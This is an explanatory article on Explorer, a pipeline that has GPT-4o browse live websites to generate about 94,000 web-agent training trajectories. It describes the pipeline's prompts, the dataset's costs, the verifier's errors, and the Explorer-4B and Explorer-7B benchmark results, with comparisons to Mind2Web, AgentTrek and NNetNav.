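# Explorer: generating web-agent training data through automated exploration

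## Web agents and the shortage of training data

Explorer is a method for producing training data for web agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on websites by clicking, typing and scrolling. A language model browses live websites and works out a task as it goes, and software saves the session as an example from which a smaller model can learn. The name also refers to the resulting dataset of about 94,000 sessions and to two small web agents, Explorer-4B and Explorer-7B, that the researchers trained on part of it. Pahuja, Lu and colleagues (2025) developed Explorer because open models lagged well behind people on live websites, and a main reason was that large, varied collections of recorded browsing sessions hardly existed.

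### One task, step by step

Suppose someone asks a web agent to find the cheapest umbrella in an online shop. The agent receives the shop's homepage and chooses an action, typing "umbrella" into the search box. A program that controls the browser carries out the action, which brings up a page of umbrellas. The agent then chooses to sort them by price. The next page lists the cheapest umbrella first, so the agent stops and reports its name and price.

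Agents differ in what they receive at each step. A page's code is usually too long to provide in full. In *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) counted an average of 1,135 elements on the pages they collected. Many agents therefore get the accessibility tree, a structured text list of the page's elements made for screen readers, in which the search box might appear as "[14] textbox: Search". A multimodal language model, which takes images as well as text, can also work from a screenshot.

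Both have drawbacks. The text versions are noisy. Su (2024), in *A holistic and critical look at language agents*, cites a survey that found accessibility errors on 95.9% of homepages. With a screenshot, the model has difficulty indicating where on the image to click. One remedy is set-of-mark, which puts numbered labels on the elements in the screenshot so that the model can answer with a number. With either text or screenshots, the agent has to turn an intention, such as "search for umbrellas", into an operation on the right element. Researchers call this grounding.

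The saved record of one attempt is a trajectory: the task description, what the agent saw at each step, and what it did. He, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *OpenWebVoyager*, give a formal version. Write q for the task, oₜ for what the agent receives at step t, hₜ for the short piece of reasoning the model writes before acting, and aₜ for the action. The model π produces its next thought and action from everything that came before:

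(hₜ, aₜ) ~ π( · | q, o₁, h₁, a₁, …, oₜ)

A trajectory of n steps is then the whole sequence:

τ = (o₁, h₁, a₁, …, oₙ, hₙ, aₙ)

Each trajectory ends with a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. A real shopping site doesn't provide this reward, so another way is needed to check that the umbrella was the cheapest. Most projects use a verifier, a second language model that reads the trajectory and judges whether it accomplished the task.

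Trajectories become training data through fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on examples of the desired behaviour. Each step in a trajectory is one training example. The model receives the task, the history and the current page, and training raises the probability of the recorded thought and action. One trajectory therefore provides multiple examples. *NNetNav* (Murty, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) obtained about 100,000 examples from about 10,000 trajectories.

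### Why the web does not supply its own examples

Language models learn mostly from text that people have left online, and very little of that text records how anybody used a site. A hotel review is evidence that someone booked a room, but it doesn't record which calendar they opened, what they typed or which button failed the first time. Su makes the general point in slides that agents have to learn to perceive, decide and act, while internet data mostly contain only the results of those processes. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2024) add in *AgentTrek* that developers had trained language models mainly to give informative answers, which is a different skill from making a long series of decisions on changing pages.

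Screen recordings show the process but don't label what the person clicked or typed. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VideoAgentTrek*, therefore had to develop a way to recover the actions before they could train on such videos.

General knowledge of the web only partly makes up for the lack of training data, because sites differ in small but important ways. Murty and colleagues give the example of choosing a flight, where one site has a text field for airport codes and another has a drop-down menu. A model that has never used a site cannot reliably predict which it will find. In their tests, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B, with no training on trajectories, completed 1% of the tasks in WebArena, a benchmark built from self-hosted copies of common kinds of website. The much larger GPT-4 had completed about 14%.

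### Mind2Web: people demonstrate the tasks

The obvious way to get more training data is to pay people to use websites while software records them. Deng and colleagues at Ohio State did this on 137 popular real sites for Mind2Web, which they released in 2023. They hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker saw a site, a short description and ten sample tasks suggested by ChatGPT, and then had to propose different ones. The worker carried out each accepted task one action at a time, clicking an element and then confirming what to do with it.

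Even careful human demonstrations needed correction in a good share of cases. The researchers checked all 2,411 by hand and discarded 61, leaving 2,350 with an average of 7.3 actions each. The most common fault was a task description that did not quite match what the worker had done, which they reworded in 390 cases. They also cut unnecessary steps from 187 demonstrations.

Fewer than half of these trajectories (1,009) are available for training. Deng and colleagues set aside the other 1,341 to test agents on new tasks, websites and subject areas.

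Money may not have been the main obstacle to collecting more human demonstrations. Pahuja and colleagues list Mind2Web at $0.85 per trajectory, or about $2,000 for the whole dataset, which is not much for a research group. That figure presumably leaves out the hours researchers spent choosing sites, screening proposals and checking results, which would become unmanageable for a dataset fifty or a hundred times the size. *AutoSurfer* (2026), a more recent data-generation project, still describes human demonstrations as accurate but prohibitively expensive and small in scale.

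### Three automatic routes

By late 2024 several groups were instead using AI models to produce synthetic training data. A strong model can attempt almost any task it is given, so the hard part was finding thousands of varied, feasible tasks. Pahuja and colleagues compared their pipeline with three earlier ways of finding tasks and saw a weakness in each.

Explorer groups OpenWebVoyager with methods in which a model first makes up tasks from a site's homepage or from memory. This is only partly right, because a model invented just 300 of the 1,516 tasks OpenWebVoyager began with, which covered 48 main websites. Another 516 came from Mind2Web and 460 from users of another system, and He et al. wrote 240 easy ones themselves. A GPT-4o agent attempted all the tasks, and the team kept 1,165 trajectories that reached an answer, right or wrong.

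The description fits the later rounds much better. In each of three rounds, a model generated 480 new tasks by imitating existing ones, and the agent under training tried each up to five times, with GPT-4o as verifier. The rounds produced only 152, 205 and 207 successful trajectories. In the last round, the agent delivered an answer on 91.5% of its first tries, but GPT-4o accepted only 18.8% of them. Without a verifier, most of the attempts that agent finished would have gone into the training data as bad examples.

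Murty and colleagues argue in more detail against inventing tasks before exploring a site. A model that has seen only the landing page will generate tasks that sound plausible but may be impossible, such as deleting a forum post that the user has no right to delete. It also cannot generate tasks about content deeper in the site, such as a question about a particular contributor to a project on a code-hosting service.

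AgentTrek takes its tasks from existing how-to articles instead of inventing them. Xu and colleagues started from RedPajama, a public collection of web text with 20.8 billion entries. Keyword rules cut these to 68.8 million, and a small classifier cut them further to 18.8 million likely tutorials, from which they selected 23,430. A language model rewrote each tutorial into a standard form with a goal, steps and an expected outcome. GPT-4o then followed the steps on the live site, and a GPT-4o verifier checked the result. This left 10,398 successful trajectories on 127 websites, consistent with the 10,400 that Pahuja and colleagues list.

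The tutorial's instructions clearly helped. In a trial on 400 tasks, the agent succeeded on 52% with the tutorial and on about 16% with only the goal. Each attempt cost about 22 cents and roughly four in ten succeeded, so a good trajectory cost 55 cents. The verifier agreed with human judges 84% of the time, so some trajectories counted as good may not be.

Pahuja and colleagues see AgentTrek's dependence on tutorials as its limitation, and *AutoSurfer* makes the same point. Sites without how-to articles contribute no data, and neither do tasks too ordinary for anyone to write up. AgentTrek's numbers support this criticism. It searched billions of entries but covered ten fewer websites than Mind2Web, whose sites were picked by hand.

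NNetNav browses first and names the task afterwards. A language model plays a made-up user with some plausible interest in the site and starts clicking. After every four actions, the system uses a second prompt to infer what task the session so far could have been carrying out, and a third to score whether the actions fit that task. If they do, the partial session becomes a training example and the browsing continues, up to 40 actions. Otherwise the system abandons the session, on the assumption that a meaningful long task should consist of meaningful shorter ones. Because the model took the actions without a set task, it afterwards rewrites each one to suit the inferred task.

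This project is the closest of the three to Explorer. Pahuja and colleagues criticize its limited reach, citing 6,000 trajectories from 4 sandboxed sites, which are private copies run on the researchers' own machines. Those figures match only the earlier release. The project's code page, *NNetNav*, dates the 6,000-trajectory dataset to November 2024 and a major update to 4 February 2025, about two weeks before the first version of the Explorer paper. In the updated paper, Murty and colleagues report over 10,000 trajectories from 20 sites, 15 of them live.

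The updated results still support the worry about sandboxes. Murty and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B once on sandbox trajectories and once on live ones, then tested both versions on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live sites. The version trained on sandbox data completed 28.1% of the tasks, and the one trained on live data completed 35.2%. The untrained model completed only 4.4%, so sandbox training helped a lot, but some of the skill did not carry over to live sites. Twenty sites is also still a small part of the web, and the 15 live ones are the same sites WebVoyager uses, so these scores are weak evidence of how such an agent would do on a site it had never visited.

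In early 2025, Pahuja and colleagues described their dataset as the largest and most diverse of its kind. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) lists a dataset called Insta with a size of 150,000.

### Who made Explorer

Vardaan Pahuja of Ohio State and Yadong Lu of Microsoft Research contributed equally to the Explorer paper. Lu led the project, and Pahuja did part of the work as an intern at Microsoft. The other authors are Corby Rosset, Boyu Gou, Arindam Mitra, Spencer Whitehead, Yu Su of Ohio State and Ahmed Hassan Awadallah of Microsoft. Su and Awadallah are listed last, as senior researchers in this field usually are. The paper appeared in July 2025 in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a companion volume to the main proceedings of the association's annual conference.

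Su co-directs Ohio State's language-processing group and is a former Microsoft researcher, according to a biography published by Snorkel AI. Explorer continues a line of work there. Su was a corresponding author of Mind2Web, whose agents read page code and picked an element from a multiple-choice list. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) introduced SeeAct, which added screenshots. The same team matched Mind2Web's pages with their images to make Multimodal-Mind2Web. Later in 2024, UGround dropped the page code. It takes a screenshot and a phrase such as "hollow heart button" and returns the coordinates to click. Its training data were already synthetic, with phrases written by language models and fixed rules. Gou worked on SeeAct, UGround and Explorer.

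In the 2024 slides, which predate the Explorer paper, Su argued that synthesizing data with language models might uncover some of the hidden processes that the web does not record. Su also wrote that imitation is unlikely to be enough for an agent meant to work anywhere, which will have to explore and learn by trial and error. Explorer only partly follows this approach, since a large model does the exploring and the small agents then learn by imitating its record.

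## How the Explorer pipeline generates a trajectory

Pahuja and colleagues' Explorer pipeline starts with a website and no task. GPT-4o fills four roles, with a different prompt for each. The proposer uses the homepage to propose a task a visitor might do there, then takes the first step. After each further step, the refiner rewrites the task to match the actions taken and the information found so far. When the session ends, the summarizer writes a final task description from the record, and the verifier judges whether the session accomplished it. Playwright, a program for controlling browsers, carries out the actions on the live site.

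### From a deals page to one router

The paper's main example begins on Amazon's homepage. The proposer receives the web address, a screenshot and the accessibility tree. It returns a task ("Find today's deals on Amazon"), a first action in plain words (click the "Today's Deals" link) and the same action in a form software can execute, such as "click [127]", where the number identifies an element on the page. Pahuja and colleagues instruct the proposer to be creative but propose only tasks that the site supports and that need no login.

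The click opens a page of discounts, and the refiner takes over. It receives the current task, the list of actions so far, and the new page's screenshot and accessibility tree. It chooses the next action and updates the task. Here it clicks an eero Pro 6E, a Wi-Fi router at 36% off, and changes the task to buying a "Lightning deal" item with a discount of at least 30%. The router's link is element 289 in the accessibility tree, so the executable action is "click [289]". In the next round the refiner clicks "Buy Now" and narrows the task to checking out with that router.

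The most important rule in the refiner's prompt is that the updated task must fit the whole history plus the new action. If the task only had to fit the latest action, it could drift and leave earlier steps without a purpose. Other rules address common mistakes. The refiner must not repeat a click or retype text if the first attempt didn't change the page, because it has probably picked the wrong element. Its plain-language action must also match the executable one. The refiner continues until it considers the actions sufficient for a complete task, encounters a request to log in or enter card details, or reaches a step limit.

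The summarizer receives the site's address, the full list of actions and all the screenshots. The prompt printed in the paper doesn't include the refiner's last version of the task, so the summarizer writes a description from scratch. The description must contain a verb such as "buy", "find" or "compare", name the website, and include constraints such as a budget or product features. For the Amazon session, it writes "Buy the Amazon eero Pro 6E mesh Wi-Fi router on Amazon."

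That sentence is accurate, but it omits the discount. The training example would therefore pair an instruction to buy a particular router with a click on "Today's Deals", although a person given that instruction would more likely use the search box. The final description can match the end of a session without explaining the earlier actions.

The verifier receives the description, the actions, all the screenshots and a text version of the last page, which may include content that the screenshot doesn't show. It writes out its reasoning and then "success" or "failure". Its prompt, which Pahuja and colleagues adapted from earlier work on automatic evaluation, has separate criteria for purchases, information searches, navigation and changes to a page's content. It marks the Amazon session a success on the grounds that the agent added the router to the cart and began the checkout. The reasoning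 is slightly wrong, since none of the three actions in the example is a separate "add to cart" step, but the verdict follows the rules.

### Fitting the task to the actions

The pipeline's central idea is to settle the details of a task only after the model has seen them on the site. A task written in advance may be impossible, for instance because the product is out of stock. The model added the router to the task only after seeing it on the page with its discount. A task made this way is feasible because the session that produced it also records how to do it. NNetNav gets a similar benefit by naming tasks after browsing, but the Explorer pipeline has a task from the first click, so each action has a purpose when the model takes it.

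A task is feasible by construction only if the actions worked and the description matches them. Neither condition always holds, so the pipeline still needs a verifier.

Refinement also makes the tasks more varied. Pahuja and colleagues counted about 53,000 distinct first proposals and 81,000 distinct final descriptions among the 94,000 successful trajectories. The count treats any difference in wording as a new task, so it is better evidence of varied instructions than of varied skills. For example, buying two different routers on the same site would count as two tasks even if the clicks were nearly identical.

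The paper is inconsistent about how vague the first proposal should be. In the main text, Pahuja and colleagues write that they instruct the proposer to give high-level, abstract tasks, but the prompt in their appendix requires "clear and specific" tasks with concrete constraints and made-up details such as names and numbers. "Find today's deals on Amazon" fits the main text better. Perhaps GPT-4o often stayed vague despite the prompt, or perhaps the researchers used a different version of the prompt for some runs. The difference matters for rerunning the pipeline because a very specific first proposal could bring back the problem of asking for things the site doesn't have.

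### Websites, actions and saved data

Pahuja and colleagues took their starting addresses from two lists. The top 100 sites from Similarweb, a company that measures web traffic, let people book flights, reserve tables or use government services. About 49,000 more addresses come from Tranco, a ranking of popular sites that researchers designed to resist manipulation. The team removed sites with violent or explicit content.

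The Explorer dataset contains 94,000 successful trajectories from about 49,000 addresses, an average of fewer than two per site. It therefore gives an agent examples of many page layouts, but rarely of the same site used in several ways.

The actions in the dataset are also unevenly distributed:

| Action | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Click an element | 415,000 | 57% |
| Scroll up or down | 213,000 | 29% |
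| Type text | 62,000 | 9% |
| Go to an address | 26,000 | 4% |
| Choose from a drop-down list | 5,000 | 0.7% |
| Search on Google | 4,000 | 0.6% |

The Google searches come from a subset of about 4,000 trajectories in which GPT-4o first had to find the right website. Typing occurs less than once per trajectory on average, and choosing from a drop-down list occurs about once in every 19 trajectories. The drop-down figure understates how often the trajectories involve menus, because some sites build their menus from ordinary clickable elements. Even so, most of the sessions consist of following links and scrolling, with little form-filling.

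For each step, the pipeline saves the screenshot with and without set-of-mark labels, the page's HTML, the accessibility tree, and the action in both its plain-language and executable forms. This adds up to 720,000 screenshots and 33.3 million page elements, or about 46 elements per screenshot. Because each step is saved in several formats, the same session can train agents that use text, images, or both.

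### Stopping before login and payment

The proposer and refiner have instructions to stop if a page asks for a login or credit card information. A separate GPT-4o prompt checks the last screenshot for a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. Pahuja and colleagues describe these rules as an ethical safeguard that prevents real purchases and bookings. They also spread the sessions across many sites to limit the load on each, and monitored a sample of trajectories for compliance with the sites' access policies.

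The safeguard depends on GPT-4o following its instructions, and the printed rules don't cover every case. Some restaurants take reservations with only a name and a phone number, and the prompts encourage the model to use made-up personal details. The model could submit such a form without breaking the login rule or the card rule. Pahuja and colleagues don't report this happening.

Since the agent can't pay, the verifier counts a purchase task as complete once the product is in the cart or the checkout page is open, even if the next page requires a login. Under a stricter definition, nearly every shopping task would fail. Trajectories with the instruction "buy" therefore never include a completed purchase.

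An agent therefore can't learn from this data how to finish a purchase: signing in, entering an address and card number, checking the total, placing the order and recognizing the confirmation. It also can't learn to work with email, bank accounts, past orders or anything else behind a login. Many users would want an agent to pause before spending their money, and a checkout page is a sensible place to do so, but the trajectories end the task there, with no example of asking the user for approval. Microsoft's later Fara models have explicit rules for such moments. *BrowserForge* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a newer data-generation project, avoids the mismatch by excluding tasks that require registration, login or payment.

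Tasks that look up information have a similar gap, such as one in the Explorer dataset to convert 100 US dollars to euros. The proposer and refiner can click, type, select, scroll or stop, but "stop" takes no text, so they can't report the answer. They can only end the session on a page that displays it. Yet the verifier's prompt requires the agent's response to contain the information. Pahuja and colleagues don't explain how the verifier handles this, though it may accept an answer visible on the last page.

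### How many attempts succeeded

The pipeline made about 175,000 attempts, and the verifier accepted 94,000 of them. The run took 50 hours with 60 parallel processes, or about one minute per attempt for each process.

The accepted trajectories average 7.7 steps. Pahuja and colleagues classify them by number of steps alone: 8,200 are easy (2–4 steps), 44,300 are medium (5–7 steps) and 41,200 are hard (8–12 steps). Since 29% of all actions are scrolls, some of the "hard" tasks may just involve long pages.

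A more serious problem is that some of the 94,000 trajectories probably did not succeed. The researchers had people check a random sample of 100, and the verifier's judgments matched theirs on 81. This is comparable to earlier work, as Pahuja and colleagues say, but most of the errors were failures that the verifier accepted. Of the 53 trajectories it accepted, the human judges considered 14 to be failures, while it wrongly rejected only 5.

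About 26% of the accepted trajectories in the sample did not accomplish their task. If that rate holds for the whole dataset, around 25,000 of the 94,000 "successful" trajectories failed. The sample is small and is consistent with rates from about 16% to 40%. Even at 16%, about 15,000 of the trajectories would be failures.

Such errors are hard to avoid on live websites because, as Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoWebWorld*, a verifier sees only the rendered page. After a click on "Add to cart", the page may change, but the verifier can't check whether the shop's system recorded the right item, quantity and discount. The researchers instead had AI models build artificial websites from an explicit list of possible states and the rules for moving between them, so that a program can confirm that a session reached its goal. They produced 11,663 trajectories this way, but from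 only 29 artificial sites, which lack most of the variety of the live web.

Pahuja and colleagues also examined trajectories that people had marked as failures. Two causes were the most common:

- **Grounding errors during refinement.** The executable action doesn't match the plain-language one. The model might write that it is clicking on a red jacket while the number belongs to a blue one. The summarizer then bases its description on something that never happened.
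- **Invented details in the summary.** The summarizer adds a goal or constraint that was not part of the session.

Both break the match between task and actions that feasibility by construction depends on. The remaining failures came from pages that didn't respond, sessions that hit the step limit, and technical obstacles such as logins, media playback problems and bot detection. Pahuja and colleagues list incoherent tasks as a limitation of letting a model explore by itself. They also list the cost of commercial models and the lack of data from sites that require a login.

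Tang and colleagues have since generated 203,238 trajectories, each from a different website, using addresses from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. They criticize the Explorer pipeline for relying on a curated list of sites, and their coverage is about four times as wide. Their total includes failed attempts, as does the Explorer pipeline's smaller total of 175,000. Filtering kept about 30% of their steps, or roughly 600,000, while the Explorer dataset has about 720,000 steps in accepted trajectories.

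BrowserForge chooses its task before acting. One model call suggests three tasks from the starting page, another picks the most feasible, and an agent then attempts it. BrowserForge's lower yield is consistent with the idea that fitting the task to the actions helps, but the evidence is weak because the two projects used different models, websites and filters.

### What a trajectory costs

Nearly all of the reported cost is payment for GPT-4o. Each proposal or refinement step uses about 3,600 tokens (words or parts of words) of text, which cost 0.9 cents at the price of $2.50 per million tokens that Pahuja and colleagues give. The screenshot adds 0.28 cents, and the model's output probably accounts for the rest of the 1.28 cents they list per step. The summary costs 2.581 cents and the verification 2.381 cents, each about twice as much as a step, because both require all the screenshots.

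An average attempt therefore costs:

7.7 × $0.0128 + $0.02581 + $0.02381 ≈ $0.148

Failed attempts cost money too. Pahuja and colleagues estimate a success rate of 53.1%, so the cost per successful trajectory is:

$0.148 ÷ 0.531 ≈ $0.28

The paper doesn't give a total cost for the dataset, but 175,000 attempts at $0.148 each come to roughly $26,000. That excludes salaries, computers, test runs and the CAPTCHA check, which is missing from the paper's cost table. If a quarter of the accepted trajectories are failures, the cost of each successful one rises to about 38 cents.

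Wu and colleagues list the Explorer dataset at $0.15 per trajectory and AgentTrek at $0.55, but Explorer's figure is per attempt while AgentTrek's is per success. Explorer's cost per successful trajectory is $0.28, about half of AgentTrek's. Wu and colleagues put their own cost at $0.04, and their method doesn't require paying a model to explore live sites or judge the results.

### Code without the data

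Pahuja and colleagues released on GitHub the code for generating trajectories, training the agents and running the evaluations. Its MIT licence allows almost any use, including commercial. To generate a trajectory, a user supplies a starting web address, a maximum number of steps and a key for OpenAI's paid service.

The trajectories do not appear to be public. The repository's instructions, last updated in July 2025, have no download link, and the training commands have only a placeholder for the dataset's location. Pahuja and colleagues' project website had no download in January 2026, and Pahuja's homepage linked only to the paper and that website in May. In July 2026, the paper's page on Hugging Face, where researchers commonly share datasets and models, listed neither a dataset nor a trained model.

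Other researchers can therefore reuse the method but can't inspect the 94,000 trajectories or measure the share of bad examples. Rerunning the pipeline at full scale would cost about $26,000 at the original prices and would produce a different dataset, because the websites have changed since.

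## What the trained models achieved

Pahuja and colleagues trained their two agents on about a third of the Explorer dataset. To save computing time, they selected 40,000 of the 94,000 trajectories. They then dropped any with more than two scrolls so that the agents wouldn't learn to scroll habitually. They fine-tuned two small multimodal models on the remaining 30,000 or so. Microsoft's Phi-3.5V, with 4.2 billion parameters, became Explorer-4B, and Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-7B became Explorer-7B. If the verifier's error rate from the human check holds for this subset, nearly 8,000 of the 30,000 trajectories show an agent failing its task.

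The researchers trained separate versions of each named model for different tests. For live websites, they made two passes through the trajectories, drawing one random step from a trajectory at a time. For recorded pages, they made ten passes and drew evenly from all the steps. The runs took 12 to 17 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. All the scores date from early 2025, and newer small agents have done much better.

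### Live websites: Mind2Web-Live

Mind2Web-Live, which Pan, Kong and colleagues introduced in *WebCanvas* (2024), is the most realistic of the tests. They took tasks from Mind2Web, removed those that no longer worked on the real sites, and marked checkpoints that every valid route must pass through. For example, the task of finding limousine parking with free Wi-Fi on Yelp has a checkpoint at a web address that includes the Wi-Fi filter. The agent's step success rate is the share of checkpoints it reaches, averaged over tasks. A task counts as a full success only if the agent reaches all of its checkpoints.

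The test set has 104 tasks. Nine of the websites blocked Pahuja and colleagues' agents, so their main results cover the 83 tasks on the other 37 sites. An appendix gives results for all 104.

| Model | Full task success, 83 reachable tasks | Full task success, all 104 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5V before training | 2.4% (2 tasks) | 1.9% (2 tasks) |
| Explorer-4B | 18.1% (15) | 16.4% (17) |
| Qwen2-VL-7B before training | 14.5% (12) | 12.5% (13) |
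| Explorer-7B | 19.3% (16) | 16.4% (17) |
| GPT-4o | 25.3% (21) | 22.1% (23) |
| GPT-3.5 | 15.4% (copied) | 15.4% (16) |
| Qwen2-72B | 15.4% (copied) | 15.4% (16) |

The smaller model clearly improved, from completing 2 tasks to completing 15. Part of that gain may come from learning the basics, such as writing actions in the required format, since a model that gets the format wrong will fail almost every task even if it can otherwise navigate websites well.

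Explorer-7B's gain of four tasks is harder to distinguish from chance. Its step success rate also rose, from 40.2% to 45.3%. But the number of tasks on which it missed at most one checkpoint stayed at 29, so training helped it finish some tasks it had nearly completed before but did not bring it close to finishing more.

For the 83 tasks, Pahuja and colleagues also reported the best score from three runs, because sites were sometimes unavailable. In Pan and colleagues' tests, repeated runs of the same model had standard deviations of about 1 to 4 percentage points. The best of three runs is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so reporting it could add one to three points to a score. The untrained models were scored the same way, but the copied figures for GPT-3.5 and Qwen2-72B probably were not.

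The copied figures are a bigger problem for Pahuja and colleagues' claim that Explorer-4B outperforms both GPT-3.5 and Qwen2-72B, which has about 17 times as many parameters. They took the 15.4% for each from Pan and colleagues, who had tested on all 104 tasks, and compared it with their own scores on the 83 reachable ones. On the full set, both Explorer models lead by one task, 17 to 16, but Qwen2-72B reached more of the checkpoints, 40.9% compared with 36.7% for Explorer-4B and 36.9% for Explorer-7B.

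A one-task lead means little on this test because scores can change with the test setup. The GPT-3.5 figure comes from a Linux machine in the United States. When Pan and colleagues ran the same model on Windows, it scored 8.65% from the United Kingdom and 21.2% from Singapore. It is fair to say that the Explorer models finished about as many tasks as these larger models and fewer than GPT-4o, which was a good result for a model with 4 billion parameters in early 2025.

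### Synthetic and human data on recorded pages

Multimodal-Mind2Web uses saved pages instead of live ones. At each step of a human demonstration, the agent sees the page as the person saw it and must choose the same element and operation. The step success rate is the share of steps on which it gets both right. A different but equally good action counts as an error.

Pahuja and colleagues trained versions of each model on synthetic data, on Mind2Web's human demonstrations, and on both. The table gives step success rates for the 7B model and for AgentTrek-7B, which has the same base model but was trained on tutorial-based trajectories. The three middle columns show results for new tasks on familiar websites, new websites in familiar subject areas, and new subject areas.

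| Training data | New tasks | New websites | New subject areas | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explorer-7B, synthetic only | 39.6% | 44.5% | 44.7% | 43.0% |
| Explorer-7B, human only | 48.3% | 52.0% | 48.1% | 49.5% |
| Explorer-7B, both | 53.2% | 56.7% | 53.0% | 54.3% |
| AgentTrek-7B, both | 55.7% | 51.4% | 52.6% | 53.2% |

Mind2Web's 1,009 human training demonstrations produced a better agent than about 30,000 synthetic trajectories did. The human demonstrations also cost less in total. At the prices Pahuja and colleagues list, they cost about $860 and the synthetic trajectories about $8,400, though the human figure leaves out the researchers' time.

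The human training data had an advantage, however, because it came from the same collection as the test steps, with the same kinds of task and the same habits of the people who recorded them. The gap between human and synthetic training is 8.7 points for new tasks on familiar websites, but only 3.4 points for new subject areas, where that advantage is smallest. For Explorer-4B, the gap falls from 11.6 points to 4.8.

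In *Synatra* (2024), Ou, Xu and colleagues converted indirect sources such as online tutorials into 100,000 synthetic demonstrations at about 3 cents each, and found that these could be more effective than the same number of human demonstrations from a limited range of subject areas. The Explorer experiment can't test this because it compares datasets of very different sizes.

Adding the synthetic trajectories to a thousand human demonstrations improved both models. The 7B model's score rose by almost the same amount in every column, between 4.7 and 4.9 points, and Explorer-4B's average score rose by 5 points, from 44.8% to 49.8%.

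Some of the test websites described as new may have appeared in the models' synthetic training data. Mind2Web's sites are popular, as are the addresses where the Explorer pipeline starts, and Pahuja and colleagues don't describe removing the test sites from the training data.

#### The lead over AgentTrek

Pahuja and colleagues attribute Explorer-7B's lead over AgentTrek-7B to the higher quality of their dataset. The lead averages 1.1 points, based on a single training and evaluation run. It comes almost entirely from new websites, and AgentTrek-7B is ahead by 2.5 points on new tasks.

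The starting points also differed. AgentTrek reports an average of 47.8% for the same base model trained on Mind2Web alone, compared with 49.5% in the Explorer experiments. AgentTrek's synthetic data therefore added 5.4 points and Explorer's added 4.8. With synthetic data only, Explorer-7B scores 3.6 points higher than AgentTrek's model, but it was trained on about three times as many trajectories.

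Explorer also had an easier version of the test. The researchers used a smaller model to narrow each page to the 50 most likely elements. Following Ou and colleagues, they ensured that the correct element was always in the agent's input, and they cropped the screenshot to show it. An agent on a real website has no such guarantee. AgentTrek's agent worked from the screenshot alone and had to give the position to click. These differences could easily account for a one-point lead.

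#### Recorded pages and live sites can disagree

A better score on recorded pages may also not mean a better agent. Pan and colleagues ran 40 tasks on both recorded pages and live sites with MindAct, the agent introduced with Mind2Web and trained on its human demonstrations. On recorded pages, MindAct got 44.3% of steps right, compared with GPT-4's 28.4%. On the live sites about a year later, it reached only 25.5% of checkpoints, while GPT-4 reached 41.1%.

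The advantage of human data on recorded pages might shrink or disappear on live ones. Pahuja and colleagues could have tested this, since their appendix lists settings and training times for live-site models trained on human data from Mind2Web and for others trained on both human and synthetic data. But their Mind2Web-Live tables have scores only for the models trained on synthetic data alone.

### Simple pages: MiniWoB++

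MiniWoB++ is a set of small artificial web pages with tasks such as clicking buttons in order, choosing from a list or filling in a form. Pahuja and colleagues used 46 of these tasks, ran each four times and averaged the results. The agents had no training on MiniWoB++, so the test measures whether skills learned on real websites carry over to very different pages.

Training considerably improved both models' scores on pages that don't resemble the shops and travel sites in the dataset. The 7B model rose from 36.96% to 53.26% and the 4B model from 35.87% to 46.74%. Explorer-4B also scored slightly higher than the larger AgentTrek-7B, which reached 45.28%. These results are some of the best evidence that the training taught general skills, though learning the action format may again explain part of the gain.

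Explorer-7B scored slightly above the 53.04% listed for GPT-4, but the difference is less than one attempt out of 184, and the GPT-4 figure comes from earlier experiments by Ou and colleagues. Matching GPT-4 on clicking and form-filling is also weak evidence of ability on longer tasks. On Mind2Web-Live, where an agent has to navigate several pages on its own, Explorer-7B completed fewer than one task in five.

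### New tasks from the pipeline

Pahuja and colleagues also used the Explorer pipeline to make 100 tasks that were not in the training data, and had the agents attempt them on live sites. Explorer-7B succeeded on 18%, Explorer-4B on 17% and GPT-4o on 16%. Before training, the two small models had succeeded on 6% and 1%, respectively.

GPT-4o scored lower on this test than when it generated the Explorer dataset, where about 53% of its sessions passed the verifier. It did better during exploration because the pipeline fitted the task to its actions, so it never had to meet a fixed goal. In this test, the task description was fixed from the start and could not be changed to fit a wrong turn. AgentTrek's trial showed a similar drop when GPT-4o had only a goal and no tutorial.

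This is good evidence for the pipeline's central idea. A model that can complete only about one in six of these tasks on request can produce a successful example about half the time if it chooses the task as it goes. Even if a quarter of the accepted sessions are really failures, the yield is around 39%.

The two-point lead over GPT-4o is weaker evidence, because it amounts to two tasks and the judge is the pipeline's own verifier. Unlike GPT-4o, the Explorer models were trained on sessions that this verifier had accepted, so they had many examples of what it counts as finishing a task, such as reaching a checkout page.

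The verifier's leniency probably didn't inflate the scores much. It accepted 14 of 56 failed sessions in the human check but only one of Phi-3.5V's 100 attempts in this test, so it must have rejected nearly all of that model's failures. It might still have accepted some failures that were more polished. Pahuja and colleagues reasonably call the test a sanity check.

### How much the amount of data mattered

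In their abstract, Pahuja and colleagues call data scaling "a key driver for improving web agent capabilities." The direct evidence for this is one experiment in which they trained Explorer-4B on 25%, 50% and 100% of the training trajectories. They tested each version on Mind2Web-Live and averaged three runs instead of taking the best.

Every measure improved as the training data increased. The largest gain came from the first quarter, roughly 7,500 trajectories if the percentages refer to the 30,000 used for training. After that the gains were gradual, and full task success rose more slowly than the step measures. An agent has to reach every checkpoint to complete a task, so reaching a few more often doesn't change the number of tasks completed.

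In the experiment, more of this data helped a 4-billion-parameter model, with diminishing returns. The experiment covered only that model and three data sizes, the largest of which was 30,000 trajectories. It didn't test whether adding the other 64,000 would help, which matters because the dataset's size is the project's main selling point.

It also can't show why more data helped. The dataset has few trajectories per website, so larger samples cover more sites. They also meant longer training if the number of training passes stayed the same. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed to compare, for example, 10,000 trajectories from 10,000 sites with 10,000 from 1,000 sites. *AutoSurfer*, which explores individual sites thoroughly, has since outperformed the Explorer method on WebArena, with a 7B model scoring up to 24.23%, so depth on each site can matter too.

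The choice of base model probably mattered more than the choice between 7,500 and 30,000 trajectories. Pahuja and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaVA-Mistral-7B, an older multimodal model, on the Explorer data. It completed 4 of the 83 tasks (4.8%), while Qwen2-VL-7B completed 16.

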